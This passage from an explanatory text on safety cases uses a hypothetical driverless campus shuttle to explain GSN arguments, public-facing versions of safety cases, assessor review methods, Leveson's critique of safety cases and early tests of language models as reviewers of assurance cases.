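Under the last sentence, the campus takes on duties that its staff have to understand. Myklebust and colleagues link each such condition to at least one hazard, name who receives it and suggest how that person can show compliance. A mechanic could follow "Measure the tread every Monday and replace any tyre below 3 mm" without the guesswork that "Maintain adequate friction" would require.

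### Layers and assurance claim points

Below the summary, a layered argument lets readers go as deep as they need. If each claim above the bottom level splits into three, a case of 364 claims has only 13 in its top three levels. The official can read those in under half an hour, then follow one or two branches to the bottom. This works only if the claims beneath each upper claim fully support it. If the tests cover only daylight, the top 13 claims must include that limit, because the official may read no further.

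Layers still become cluttered when the author mixes claims about the system, such as "The shuttle stops within ten metres", with reasons to believe a test, such as "The technicians had calibrated the speed sensor". Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues argue in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* that combining the two produces large, rambling arguments, with some material included "just in case", and makes weaknesses easy to overlook. They would restrict the main argument to claims about the system and its parts, and put the reasons for trusting it into separate confidence arguments.

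An assurance claim point shows where each confidence argument attaches. In GSN, it is a small, named black rectangle on the link between two boxes. There are three kinds, one for each kind of assertion in a diagram.

| Where the point sits | What the author asserts there | A question for the shuttle's confidence argument |
|---|---|---|
| Between a claim and the claims below it | The lower claims are enough to support the upper one | Do Goals 2 to 5 cover every way of striking a pedestrian at the crossing? |
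| Between a claim or strategy and its context | The context is appropriate and trustworthy | Does the shuttle really stay off wet roads? |
| Between a claim and its evidence | The evidence is suitable and trustworthy | Did the trials use the software that will run on campus? |

Each confidence argument has to persuade a sceptical reader of three things: that there are grounds for believing the assertion, that the author has identified the remaining gaps in knowledge, and that those gaps are too small to cause concern. Hawkins and colleagues call the gaps "assurance deficits". For the detector's test report, the grounds might be the records of the software version and the test procedure. One gap might be that every trial took place between April and September, so none had low winter sun. If the developer cannot explain why that doesn't matter, it needs to run another test.

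The SCSC added claim points to the GSN standard in 2021. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* (Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson, 2024) proposes a similar device, "operational claim points", to connect the design argument to separate arguments about safety in operation.

Moving the doubts into separate confidence arguments makes the main argument easier to read and easier to believe. An official who reads only the main argument sees a test report supporting Goal 2.1 and learns nothing about the winter sun. The developer should therefore repeat the most serious gaps in the summary.

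### What one module leaves out

GSN also lets the author divide a case into modules, for example one for each component. Wei and colleagues explain that engineers can then reuse a component's safety case when they build the component into another system. An "away goal" in one module refers to a claim that another module supports, and a "contract module" binds the modules together. The shuttle's sensor maker could write one module for its camera and supply that module to ten vehicle makers.

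A reader who sees only one module can judge only whether that module is internally consistent. For example, the camera module might justify its detection rate on the condition that the lens is cleaned daily, while the campus's operating module schedules a weekly wash. The camera and operations experts could each find their own module reasonable, yet the detection rate would be unsupported for most of the week. Someone has to read both the sensor maker's condition and the campus's commitment, which a contract between the modules should set side by side.

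Splitting a case among specialists requires a few pages that everyone reads, which set out the top claims, the assumptions that modules share and the contracts between neighbouring modules. At least one assessor should read across all the modules. The modules may still change separately. Stålhane and Myklebust point out that the people who write a main safety case often have no control over the suppliers' cases it depends on, so they need a way to learn of changes.

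### Glossary, links and walkthroughs

Most of the glossary comes from the first meeting. The most useful entries are for familiar words. Readers will look up "lidar" if they don't know it, but they have no reason to look up "approach" if they don't realize they've misunderstood it. If the city and the assessor use different words for the same thing, the glossary can list both, but each document should use only one.

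Links let readers find supporting details without the author having to copy them into the case. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) quotes Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, in which Cullen thought it enough for a safety case to point to the methods used and to where readers could find the details. Each link has to be exact. An assessor can check "Detector test report, issue 3, pages 12 to 19, software version 4.2" in a few minutes, but "see test documentation" could take an afternoon. When a supplier refuses to release a document, the link should instead name whoever has examined it.

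Readers may still need someone to explain the case to them. *Service Dependability with Continuously Revised Assurance Cases by Multiple Stakeholders* (Kuramitsu, 2015) describes people new to assurance cases sharing one in GSN. The system was a website for programming exercises, so it was not safety-critical. None of the participants had difficulty reading the diagrams after a lecture of about an hour on the notation.

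The operator and the users were much less equal at finding faults. The operator, an engineer with more than ten years' experience of running web services, raised nine objections to the developer's claims. The users raised none to the operator's claims, apart from asking for a help desk, because they knew little about running servers and trusted the operator's expertise. The servers then failed during a class because they could not handle about 40 students in one classroom. The case had assumed 100 students working from home, with at most five connected at once, and the operator had never tested the claim that the servers could cope with more.

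One project cannot show how often this happens, but it is a good reason not to assume that a reader who raises no objections is satisfied. A walkthrough of the shuttle's case should make the reader take an active part. The developer could follow one pedestrian from the kerb through detection, decision and braking, then ask the resident to think of somebody for whom the shuttle would fail. Kuramitsu asked participants to raise "risks" instead of "rebuttals" to make objecting easier. Haddon-Cave would discourage PowerPoint, which leads an audience to watch instead of think.

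### Haddon-Cave's SHAPED criteria

Haddon-Cave, the judge who led the inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in 2006, proposed six criteria for a usable safety case, known by the acronym SHAPED. For each criterion, the table gives the complaint about military safety cases that it most directly addresses and a way for the shuttle's developer to meet the criterion.

| Criterion | Complaint | For the shuttle |
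|---|---|---|
| Succinct | Long, repetitive documents, padded for their "thud factor" | A one-page summary and 13 main claims before any detail |
| Home-grown | Consultants who may never have seen the aircraft | The shuttle's engineers write the case with the staff who will run it |
| Accessible | Copies stored where front-line staff cannot reach them | Whoever decides each morning whether the shuttle runs can open the case at the depot |
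| Proportionate | Equal attention to trivial and catastrophic hazards | The crossing gets far more space than bags caught in the door |
| Easy to understand | Obscure language | "The shuttle stays in its depot when the road is wet" |
| Document-lite | Paperwork produced to satisfy a rule | A link to the braking report instead of a second report about it |

Haddon-Cave's recommendation that cases be "home-grown" only partly applies to commercial approvals. He wanted the regulator and the armed services to write the cases themselves and not outsource them to industry. In a commercial approval, the developer is part of industry, and it has to write the case because it knows the design. He also wanted operators and maintainers to have a major role, and that still applies. A driver of the campus's existing minibus, for example, probably knows more about the crossing at lunchtime than anyone at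 the shuttle company.

The criteria can also conflict. A succinct case may omit the explanation that makes it easy to understand, and an assessor cannot approve a detector from 13 claims alone. Layers and links resolve much of this conflict by keeping the detail available without making every reader go through it. A large diagram does not solve the problem. Haddon-Cave describes GSN drawings "yards long" and warns that complexity can be falsely comforting.

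Haddon-Cave also wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", so that authors would focus on managing risks instead of assuming safety. A developer can get some of that benefit without changing the name by adding a "negative safety case", which Stålhane and Myklebust suggest. It starts from "The system is unsafe if…". For the shuttle, the sentence could end with "the road is wet", "the lens is dirty" or "somebody steps out less than three metres ahead". A campus manager could post the list in the depot.

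SHAPED comes from an inquiry's judgement about what went wrong, supported by similar complaints from the railways. It is sensible advice, but it is not based on tests of what readers understood.

### TrustMe's safety case for the public

Researchers at the institute SINTEF and the university NTNU began the Norwegian project TrustMe in August 2020, with the long-term aim of a regular autonomous bus service without an operator on board. They wrote a safety case for professionals on the developer's side, which refers to the relevant standards and the evidence of compliance, and a version of one or two pages for the public. *Trust me, we have a safety case for the public* (Myklebust, Stålhane and colleagues, 2021) presents the public version. According to Myklebust, Stålhane and Jenssen (2023), this version was meant to make people aware that safety evidence exists, inform passengers about the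 safety matters that concern them and describe the vehicle's limitations openly.

The researchers found that passengers cared about things neither version covered well, so they began a third document, a "trust case". In *Trust Case and the Link to Safety Case*, Stålhane and Myklebust drew on a survey of 311 passengers and interviews with 18. AtB (2023), the public transport company in Trondheim, ran a customer survey with SINTEF during a 2020 pilot in which people ordered a self-driving bus through an app. Topics in the trust case include punctuality, wheelchair access, quick help after an accident, protection from robbery and a door that passengers can open by hand. Some of these are safety matters that an engineer focused on collisions could easily leave out.

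TrustMe's most important finding for anyone writing a public version is that trust and safety were not correlated. A page can make passengers trust the shuttle without telling them anything true about it, so a developer should not judge the page by how much trust it produces. The word "safe" won't help much either, because people define it differently. When the project asked 55 people to define safety and trust, 14 of the 44 answers about safety mentioned an objective evaluation, 13 mentioned not being in danger and 11 mentioned feeling safe. Figures also need care, because an expert reads "one in a million" as a measurement, while a member of the public may think of the one as somebody they know, according to American guidance on risk communication cited by Stålhane and Myklebust.

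In Britain, the 2022 edition of PAS 1881 requires organisations that run trials to publish an accessible version of the safety case, as Myklebust and colleagues note. BSI's *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials* (2026) describes a newer edition that applies when a safety driver or operator is in the vehicle, so that edition would cover the shuttle's early test runs but not its driverless service.

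An earlier British example shows how little a public version can contain. TRL's *Smart Mobility Living Lab Shared Research Programme* (2019) is the abridged safety case for a trial of an automated minibus in Greenwich, London. Residents can learn from it that the route has a 5 mph limit, that a trained safety driver is always at the wheel, and whom to contact with questions. It lists ten main risks, starting with collision with a pedestrian. But TRL states only that mitigations reduce every risk to a "tolerable level", and gives no test results or estimate of the remaining risk, so residents cannot judge how well the vehicle copes with pedestrians.

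### The crossing claim for three readers

A better public version keeps every qualification in the assessor's version and changes only the wording. For the hypothetical claim about detecting pedestrians, it must keep the operating conditions, the distance, the limit on the miss rate with its uncertainty, the assumption that the trials resemble real use, and the exclusion of people who step out suddenly.

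The assessor needs terms to check and documents to open:

> Goal 2.1: On the campus route, in daylight, on a dry road and at up to 25 km/h, the shuttle detects a pedestrian on the crossing from at least 20 metres away, with no more than one miss in 1,000 approaches. Evidence: The shuttle had no misses in 3,000 trials (detector test report, issue 3), which gives a 95% upper confidence limit of one in 1,000 for the miss rate. Assumption: The trials are independent and represent the people and conditions on the route. Exclusion: This goal does not cover pedestrians who step out suddenly, who are addressed in Goal 3.

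The city official has to decide whether to allow the shuttle on the road, and under what conditions:

> Permission would cover the campus route in daylight, on dry roads, at up to 25 km/h. In 3,000 trials with somebody already on the crossing, the shuttle detected the person from at least 20 metres away every time. It needs 12 metres to stop. The trials support a limit of one late or missed detection in 1,000 approaches, but not a rate of zero. A shuttle with a worse rate would have had less than one chance in 20 of passing all 3,000 trials. These figures hold only if the trials were independent and resembled real use of the crossing. They do not cover people who step out suddenly, whom the developer considers separately.

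The passenger will also cross in front of the shuttle after getting off, and needs to know what to do:

> The shuttle runs on the campus route only in daylight, on dry roads and at up to 25 km/h. We tested it 3,000 times with somebody already on the crossing, and each time it detected them from at least 20 metres away, which left enough room to stop. It could still detect somebody late, or not at all, as often as once in 1,000 times. If it failed more often than that, it would have had less than a 1 in 20 chance of passing every test. Real conditions may also differ from our tests, and some tests may have been too similar to tell us much. These tests did not cover people who step out suddenly, so nobody should step out in front of the shuttle and expect it to stop.

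The passenger's version is longer than the assessor's because "95% upper confidence limit" takes a whole sentence to put into plain words. An editor will want to shorten it, perhaps to "The shuttle stops for people on the crossing." That would be false, because the shuttle needs three metres to stop even from 10 km/h and would hit somebody who stepped onto the crossing two metres ahead. The supported claim covers only people who are already on the crossing when the shuttle is 20 metres away. Without that condition, a student could read the sentence as a promise that the shuttle will stop, and step into the road.

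### Keeping the versions together

If a developer keeps three versions of the case, any of them can fall out of date. Suppose the developer retrains the detector and runs 600 new trials without a miss. By the 3/*n* rule, the new limit is one miss in 200. The developer corrects the assessor's version but forgets the poster at the shuttle stop, which still gives one in 1,000 and so understates the limit by a factor of five. Kuramitsu's team revised its case 40 times over a two-year project, so three separate versions could have needed 120 updates. Many companies have trouble keeping even one version current. Only eight of the 17 that Stålhane and Myklebust interviewed kept records of how the product related to the safety case.

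Software can do part of this work by storing the case once. In Wei and colleagues' ACCESS method, the assurance case is a computer model linked to designs, analyses and test results. The model follows an international standard, the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel, which has separate packages for terms, engineering documents and arguments. An ordinary GSN diagram gives only the name of a test report, but this model can also record the report's location and format, so software can find and check it. When an engineer changes a document, the tool traces which claims the change may affect. It can also rerun mathematical proofs and check the argument's logic. Wei and colleagues applied ACCESS to an autonomous underwater vehicle and cite other tools that generate report text from GSN models.

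With such a model, the shuttle's developer could store the limit of one in 1,000 in one place and generate the assessor's diagram, the official's summary and the passenger's page from it. If the limit changed, the software would update the figure in all three. It would not detect that "very rarely" in an old leaflet had become misleading, or that someone had deleted the warning about stepping out. A named person therefore has to reread every version after each change, and each version should show its date and the edition of the full case it is based on. It also helps to write fewer versions, for example by giving a campus manager the official's summary if it meets their needs.

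Evidence from readers supports some of these methods better than others.

| Method | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Early meetings and shared vocabulary | Advice from experienced practitioners in the TrustMe interviews |
| Layers, claim points and modules | Reasoning and worked examples |
| A short lesson in the notation | Kuramitsu's project, where everyone could read the case but users found no weaknesses in the operator's claims |
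| Plain-language explanation | The before-and-after study in *From Regulation to Requirements* |
| A separate version for the public | Surveys and interviews that mainly concerned trust |
| Several views from one model | Engineering case studies, such as the underwater vehicle |

Most of this advice rests on experience and argument, as proponents' case for safety cases usually has, according to *Safety Cases*. In *Ethical Assurance*, Burr and Leslie (2021) want affected people to take part in deliberation about a system, and testing the text with them is a modest start. The developer could give the passenger's page to 20 students and ask whether the shuttle runs in the rain and whether it will stop if they step out two metres in front of it. If even three answer yes to the second question, the developer should rewrite the page, however much the students say they trust the shuttle.

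## How an assessor reviews a case

A developer normally reviews its own case before an authority or an independent assessor sees it. SCSC advises giving this first review to people in the company who were not closely involved in the case, or to someone who can take the authority's position and look for what would be unconvincing. It also says that the people who know a system best are often the hardest to convince. For example, the shuttle's brake engineers may have seen the shuttle do things that were never reported.

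For the outside review, SCSC's guidance uses a procedure that Kelly published in 2007. The assessor works out what the argument is, checks its form, checks that the developer has explained it fully, and only then tries to defeat it. Each stage takes more effort and knowledge than the one before, so an assessor who finds early on that half the evidence isn't connected to any claim should send the case back instead of continuing to the later stages.

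### Finding the argument and checking its form

Reviewers often have trouble finding the argument in a case. SCSC calls this search "industrial archaeology" and reports that it can lead to rounds of comments mainly about presentation. For a case written in prose, SCSC suggests marking claims, assumptions and evidence in different colours, adding cross-references, and redrawing the argument in GSN. Redrawing tests whether the assessor has understood the argument. If the assessor cannot decide where the survey of the shuttle's route belongs in the diagram, either the assessor has missed something or the developer never explained what the survey was for. Before criticising the argument, the assessor can send the diagram to the developer and ask whether it is right.

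The shuttle's case is already in GSN, so this stage should be quick. The assessor mainly checks that each box contains the kind of content its shape denotes. For example, a strategy box that reads "Braking is adequate" is wrong because it states a claim where it should describe reasoning.

In the check of form, the assessor looks for claims without support, evidence that supports nothing, and circular arguments. Software can do some of this. It would flag a circle labelled "Staff training records" if no arrow led to it, but it could miss a circular argument that runs through the documents. Suppose the detector report cites agreement with the simulator as evidence that the 3,000 trials are realistic, and the simulation report cites agreement with the trials as evidence that the simulator is realistic. Neither report compares the trials or the simulator with the campus, and the diagram shows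 no loop unless the developer draws both links.

### Checking that the explanation is complete

Next, the assessor asks whether an outsider could follow every step. Goal 3 of the shuttle's case covers people who step out suddenly. It depends on the claims that the shuttle slows to 10 km/h near the crossing when somebody is close to the kerb or something blocks the view (Goal 3.1), and that it stops within three metres from that speed (Goal 3.2). No strategy box explains why these two claims are enough. The assessor also needs to know where "near the crossing" begins and how large an object must be to count as blocking the view, since a litter bin can hide a crouching child but not a standing adult.

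The developer can answer an assessor's clarifying questions in writing, without new tests. It may already have a good answer, such as a rule that anything taller than 50 centimetres counts as an obstruction. Asking these questions before raising objections avoids needless argument, since a case can look weak just because its author explained it badly.

### Trying to defeat the argument

In the last stage the assessor asks whether the premises, taken together, are strong enough to support the conclusion. SCSC lists six things to examine.

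| What to examine | A question about the shuttle |
|---|---|
| Coverage: does the evidence reach the whole claim? | Do the detector trials include somebody who has fallen over on the crossing? |
| Dependency: do separate items share a weakness? | Do the simulation and the braking calculation use the same tyre data? |
| Definition: is the claim too narrow or too broad to be useful? | How many days a year would the "dry road" limit keep the shuttle in its depot? |
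| Directness: is the evidence about the product itself? | What does a certificate for the company's quality system show about the brakes? |
| Relevance: does the evidence bear on this claim? | Do brake tests on last year's model apply to this one? |
| Robustness: how much could change before the claim fails? | How much longer could the shuttle take to stop and still miss the pedestrian? |

A comment that names the problem, such as "lack of coverage", helps the developer more than "insufficient argument".

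The assessor also looks for defeaters, which are stated reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a reasoning step. A rebuttal is evidence that a claim is false. If the developer claims that the detector has never missed a wheelchair user, an incident report from another campus could rebut it. An undercutting defeater is a reason the conclusion may not follow even if the premises are true. In SCSC's example, a driver doing 80 mph is not breaking the speed limit if the road is private. On the campus, the rain sensor may correctly report no rain while the crossing is wet from a lawn sprinkler.

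Assurance arguments never amount to proof, so an assessor can always think of another undercutting defeater, meaning a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) therefore asks reviewers to use judgement about which defeaters the case needs to answer. For example, it should address a sprinkler that runs every morning, but probably not a sinkhole opening under the crossing.

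### Choosing which evidence to check

SCSC adds an audit of the evidence to the four stages. The assessor checks that each document exists, that it supports the claim above it and that its source is trustworthy. For example, if the developer claims to have closed every hazard, the hazard log should contain no open entries. Signs of trustworthiness include few mistakes in the document, thorough review by competent people, and suitable tools. Several errors on the first page of a test report are a reason to read the rest more carefully.

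Assessors need a plan because they cannot check everything in a large case. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. The ISA Working Group's *Guidance for Producing an ISA Plan for Assessing a Safety Case* (2016) is deliberately general, because the consequences of a failure can range from minor to catastrophic, and assessors are expected to add the requirements of their regulator and industry. For the shuttle, a reasonable plan starts with the detector and braking reports, since an error in either could injure somebody. It then adds a few documents chosen at random, because the developer can guess which ones an assessor will open and take more care over those.

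Random samples are good at finding common errors. If 30 of the 3,000 detector trials have faulty records, a random sample of 50 has about a 40% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 300 has about a 96% chance.

Checking a sample of trials is a poor way to find a single hidden miss, which matters most here because the developer reported no misses. A sample of 300 has only a one in ten chance of including it. The assessor should instead look for signs that somebody selected the results. Suppose the trial numbers run to 3,112 but the report counts only 3,000. The developer may have a good reason for leaving out 112 trials, such as rain. But if the detector missed the dummy in a valid trial among them, the results support a limit of only about one miss in 660, not one in 1,000, even when all 3,112 trials are counted.

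### Two findings on the shuttle

Suppose the assessor writes the following invented finding about braking.

> Finding 1, Goal 2.3. The track test report records 30 stops from 25 km/h, with an average stopping distance of 9.2 metres from the brake command. The shuttle was empty each time, but Goal 2.3 sets no limit on passengers. Please repeat the tests with a full load and with tyres worn to the maintenance limit.

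The developer can answer this with a day or two of track tests. If the average stopping distance grows by a tenth, to 10.1 metres, the claim in Goal 2.3 that it stays within ten metres is false. Goal 2 would still hold by a wide margin, because the shuttle would travel about 12 metres between detecting a pedestrian 20 metres away and stopping. The developer could raise the limit to 11 metres if it also checks every other claim that uses the old figure.

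A second invented finding is harder to answer.

> Finding 2, Goals 3.2 and 4. The fault tests show that the shuttle has half its normal braking when one of its two brake circuits fails. From 10 km/h it then needs 4.1 metres to stop, but Goal 3.2 allows 3. No sensor detects the loss of a circuit, so the shuttle could run in this state until the weekly inspection. Please change the design or the operating limits and resubmit Goals 3 and 4.

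More testing will not help, because the developer's own results already show the problem. Goals 3.2 and 4 each looked sound on their own. The braking tests used working brakes, and the fault tests began far enough from the crossing for weaker brakes to stop the shuttle in time. Nobody had considered a pedestrian stepping out in front of a shuttle with only one working brake circuit.

The developer could lower the speed near the crossing to 8 km/h, so that the shuttle would stop in 2.9 metres with only one circuit working. Alternatively, it could fit stronger brakes, or add pressure sensors that make the shuttle park as soon as a circuit fails, which would cut the period of danger from as much as a week to perhaps a minute. The assessor should leave the choice to the developer, because an assessor who recommends the sensors will later have to judge their own recommendation.

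### The iTest questions

Holloway and Wasson (2021), in *A Primer on Argument Assessment*, give assessors a more detailed procedure called iTest. The assessor isolates one step of the argument, meaning one conclusion and its immediate support, and asks four questions whose initials spell SPRY:

1. Is the *syntax* proper? There should be one conclusion that can be true or false, at least one premise, a statement of the reasoning, definitions of unfamiliar terms and a correct reference for each document.
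2. Are the *premises* believable and relevant?
3. Is the *reasoning* relevant, and consistent with current knowledge?
4. Is saying *yes* to the conclusion justified, at the level of confidence the decision requires?

A premise is believable if it is common knowledge, experts in the field accept it, an accepted document establishes it, or everyone involved has agreed to assume it. If a premise rests on a lower step of the argument, the assessor provisionally treats it as true. For example, to judge whether Goals 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3 establish Goal 2, the assessor supposes that the detector, the decision software and the brakes all perform as claimed, and asks only whether the shuttle would then stop. This keeps doubts about the detector, which the assessor examines later, from affecting the judgement about the logic.

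The assessor can't answer the fourth question until somebody sets the required level of confidence. Holloway and Wasson compare American civil courts, which generally ask whether a claim is more likely than not, with criminal courts, which require proof beyond reasonable doubt. If a person picks a number from 1 to 20 at random, the claim that it is below 12 has an 11 in 20 chance of being true, which meets the civil standard but not the criminal one. The authority therefore has to tell the shuttle's assessor how confident it needs to be.

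When every step has an answer, the assessor follows each failure upwards. If the evidence does not support Goal 2.3, the assessor can no longer treat that goal as a believable premise and has to reconsider Goal 2, then Goal 1. The developer receives a list of everything to repair.

A case of 364 claims, each with its own support, would take 364 steps, or about 61 hours at ten minutes per step. Holloway and Wasson did not present iTest as the best possible method, and in 2021 they considered its practical value undetermined. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* mentions some early use of iTest in aerospace.

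### Fallacies in three real safety cases

In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues looked for faulty reasoning in three published safety cases. Two of the researchers read each case independently, marked what they thought was wrong and then agreed on a list.

| Safety case | Part they read | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Different fallacies on the final list |
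|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced vertical spacing between aircraft in Europe | Nine pages of GSN | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste store in Swiss clay | 22 pages of text | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Air traffic management across European airspace | Two pages of GSN | 10 | 8 | 14 |

The two reviewers' findings overlapped little. The totals imply that both marked the same fallacy only four times in the first case and four times in the third. Part of the difference was only in how they marked a recurring faulty inference, which reviewer A stopped marking and reviewer B marked every time. But each reviewer also found two examples of misleading language in the first case that the other did not mark. A second assessor is therefore worth the expense, and a report of no faults from a single assessor is weaker evidence than it seems.

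The most common fault in the aircraft-spacing case was evidence that was irrelevant to the claim above it. The case used four statements to support a claim about the validity of flight-crew training, but three of them showed only that someone had specified parts of the training. A shuttle developer would make the same mistake by citing a written procedure for replacing tyres as evidence that the tyres have enough tread. In the airspace case, the argument covered each region separately and left out what happens when an aircraft passes from one controller to the next. Finding 2, on the shuttle's brakes, is a similar fault because the assessor can see it only by considering two parts of the argument together.

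Greenwell and colleagues later compiled 33 fallacies for engineers without training in logic, including unrepresentative samples, false precision and ignoring available counter-evidence. They studied only three cases, two of them preliminary, and did not examine whether the systems themselves were unsafe. The counts show that faulty reasoning gets into serious safety cases, but they do not measure how often it leads to an accident.

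### Checklists and defeaters in practice

For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases, 16 of them as reviewers. All 19 had used some form of review. Only five described checking each reasoning step systematically, as iTest requires, and one worried that colleagues trusted peer review too much. Twelve had used defeaters and nine had used checklists.

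Practitioners take their checklists from standards such as UL 4600 or from their company's own experience. A checklist quickly reveals a missing topic, such as wheelchair users, if the topic is on the list but not in the case. It is less effective at revealing poor reasoning. For example, the shuttle's case would pass an entry on whether the developer had considered brake failure, because Goal 4 covers that topic.

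One participant's team already produced a safety case for every release of its product. When the team deliberately looked for defeaters, or reasons to doubt the argument, it found about 25 problems it had not seen before, about 12 of which had no easy fix. This is one person's recollection, and another round of ordinary review might have found some of the same problems, though the earlier cases had presumably gone through review too.

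Participants also described difficulties with defeaters. Unlike a check through a list of components, a search for defeaters has no natural end. The shuttle's developer could hold sessions with different people until two in a row produce nothing new. This stopping rule is arbitrary, but the developer can at least set it before the search begins. Some defeaters only restate a claim as a doubt. For example, "The shuttle might not stop within ten metres" adds nothing to Goal 2.3, but a long list of such entries can make a case look thoroughly tested.

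Practitioners disagreed about what to do with a defeater after answering it. Some would keep it in the case as a record of the problem and its solution. Others feared that readers unfamiliar with the method would seize on the problem, and a developer's lawyer would probably share that concern. Without a record, though, the next assessor may spend an afternoon rediscovering the same problem.

Fourteen of the 19 people interviewed used their assessment results to communicate with managers and others who had an interest in the system. Only six described using them to support a decision to deploy it. The interview questions were open-ended, so some people may have used the results in ways they did not mention. Even so, the answers suggest that people often use assessment to explain or improve a case, and that its role in the final decision is less certain.

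Seventeen participants in a study by Diemert and colleagues said that assessing confidence had helped their projects, although three also described projects that it had harmed. Thirteen cited extra work as a barrier, and 12 complained of inadequate guidance. The researchers recruited through their own professional contacts, so the sample probably over-represents people who take safety cases seriously.

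### Leveson's objection and the replies

Greenwell and colleagues left wishful thinking out of their list of fallacies because nobody is likely to write it openly in a safety case, but it can still influence which tests an author asks for. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made a related objection to safety cases in general. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, many people suggested that the United States adopt them for offshore drilling. Leveson, who had advised the presidential commission on the spill, argued against this in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011).

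In *NYTimes*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Leveson (2014) summarised the argument that people who have to show a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook other evidence. This is confirmation bias, and reviewers are prone to it too. Leveson thought that judging each applicant's argument separately would work less well than prescriptive rules based on past experience, unless someone found a way to counter the bias.

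On the campus, an engineer who has to show that the detector finds pedestrians might book the track for a clear afternoon in June, while one who has to find out when it fails might choose a January morning with the sun just above the road. Both could write honest reports. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias.

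A contributor to the *NYTimes* thread argued that prescriptive regulation has the same problem, because bias can affect any system in which a developer selects the facts it gives a regulator. This is right, but a fixed test leaves the developer less to select. If the rule specifies the dummy, the speed and the angle of the sun, the engineer cannot wait for a time of year when the light is more favorable. The weakness of Leveson's alternative is that there is little past experience with driverless shuttles on which to base such rules.

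Hawkins answers that a safety case should examine why the system may be unsafe as well as why it is safe. Recording doubts as defeaters is a practical way to do this, and five of the 19 practitioners mentioned using their assessments to avoid confirmation bias. But the case's author still chooses which doubts to record and when to call them settled, so outsiders have to do part of the search for unwelcome evidence. *Fwd*, a summary of the dispute on the same mailing list, argued that safety cases increase the need for strong adversarial review. If so, an authority that adopts safety cases without enough reviewers takes on the bias without the main protection against it.

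Neither side of the debate over safety cases has much evidence on whether they make systems safer. Leveson pointed out that civil aviation has an excellent record under prescriptive rules, and noted in a 2011 paper that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have much higher accident rates. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, called this a "bold statement". The comparison is weak because offshore drilling would be dangerous under any rules. Leveson, too, warned in a separate post that linking countries' accident rates to their styles of regulation is "dicey at best".

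In a 2017 report for NASA, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill surveyed the literature, interviewed practitioners and set out the evidence for and against seven benefits that supporters claim for assurance cases. They did not have accident figures from comparable systems with and without cases, which would settle the matter. *Safety Cases*, which cites their work, likewise found little empirical evidence of what safety cases achieve.

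Testing reviewers is easier than comparing whole industries. Another contributor to the *NYTimes* thread proposed studying which errors reviewers miss, whether an explicit argument helps them find weaknesses, and whether leading them to expect a safe system changes the result. Researchers could give two groups of assessors the shuttle's case, with its brake fault, and tell one group that a respected company had already approved it. If that group found the fault less often, authorities would have good reason to keep earlier approvals out of the file.

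### Who pays the assessor, and who is qualified

An assessor paid by the developer has a reason not to report a finding that would delay the launch, because the annoyed client may give the next contract to someone else. This can influence even an honest assessor, since many findings are judgements on which reasonable assessors could disagree. Formal independence does not guarantee a good review either, as the independent adviser on the Nimrod aircraft's safety case showed.

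An authority could charge the developer a fee and appoint the assessor itself, which would stop the developer from shopping around for a lenient one. If the developer hires the assessor, the contract can still protect the assessor. It should give the assessor access to the raw trial records as well as the report, require the assessor to send every finding to the authority and the developer at the same time, and make payment independent of the result. The authority should also ask whether the developer has dismissed an earlier assessor, and why.

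Independent assessors often know less about the field. SCSC notes that a reviewer needs extensive knowledge of the field to notice what is missing from a case. Many of the people who know how the shuttle's camera and lidar could fail together work for companies that build such vehicles. If a city excludes everyone with ties to the industry, it may be left with assessors who can follow the argument but wouldn't think to ask about low sun.

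Authorities have trouble hiring qualified assessors for their own staff. Leveson argued that no regulator can be an expert in every kind of argument an applicant might choose, and doubted that the few people who could do the job well would accept American government pay. According to Leveson's 2014 figures, Norway had about 100 staff checking 105 offshore installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500, or one for every 58. These figures are old and concern oil platforms, but British regulators have more recently reported a similar shortage of AI specialists.

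A European regulator told Leveson that the systems in one industry had become too complex for officials to understand, so the officials relied on applicants' probability calculations. Leveson asked how they could tell whether the calculations were reasonable, and got no answer. An official who accepts the shuttle's miss rate without understanding the trials would be in the same position. Authorities could ease the shortage of expertise by sharing specialists, since someone who has reviewed pedestrian detectors for five applicants will know where to look for problems in a sixth application.

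### Language models as writers and reviewers

Researchers wanted software to help with reviews well before language models were good enough to do so. In 2016, Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues proposed using software to detect fallacies in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, because manual review was laborious and required expensive expertise. An earlier tool, AdvoCATE, helped reviewers by calculating metrics for a case.

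Yu and colleagues tested language models as reviewers of assurance cases. They turned established review criteria into formal rules describing possible problems and fixes, and wrote the rules into prompts. They then asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash to review GSN cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing, and scored the reviews on coherence, usefulness and informativeness.

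Of the four models, DeepSeek-R1 reviewed the cases best, followed by GPT-4.1, and most did relatively well. But the models sometimes made things up, and some of their comments were too general to help a developer. Yu and colleagues concluded that people still had to refine the reviews. Much stronger models have since replaced all four, so the ranking is outdated and the results probably understate what current models can do.

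Scores for coherence and usefulness also do not measure how many faults a model misses. A model could write a clear, informative review of the shuttle's case and still overlook the brakes. A more useful test would be to plant known faults in several cases, give the same cases to models and human assessors, and count the faults each finds and the false alarms each raises. Greenwell and colleagues' two reviewers disagreed so often that even a mediocre model might be useful as a third reader.

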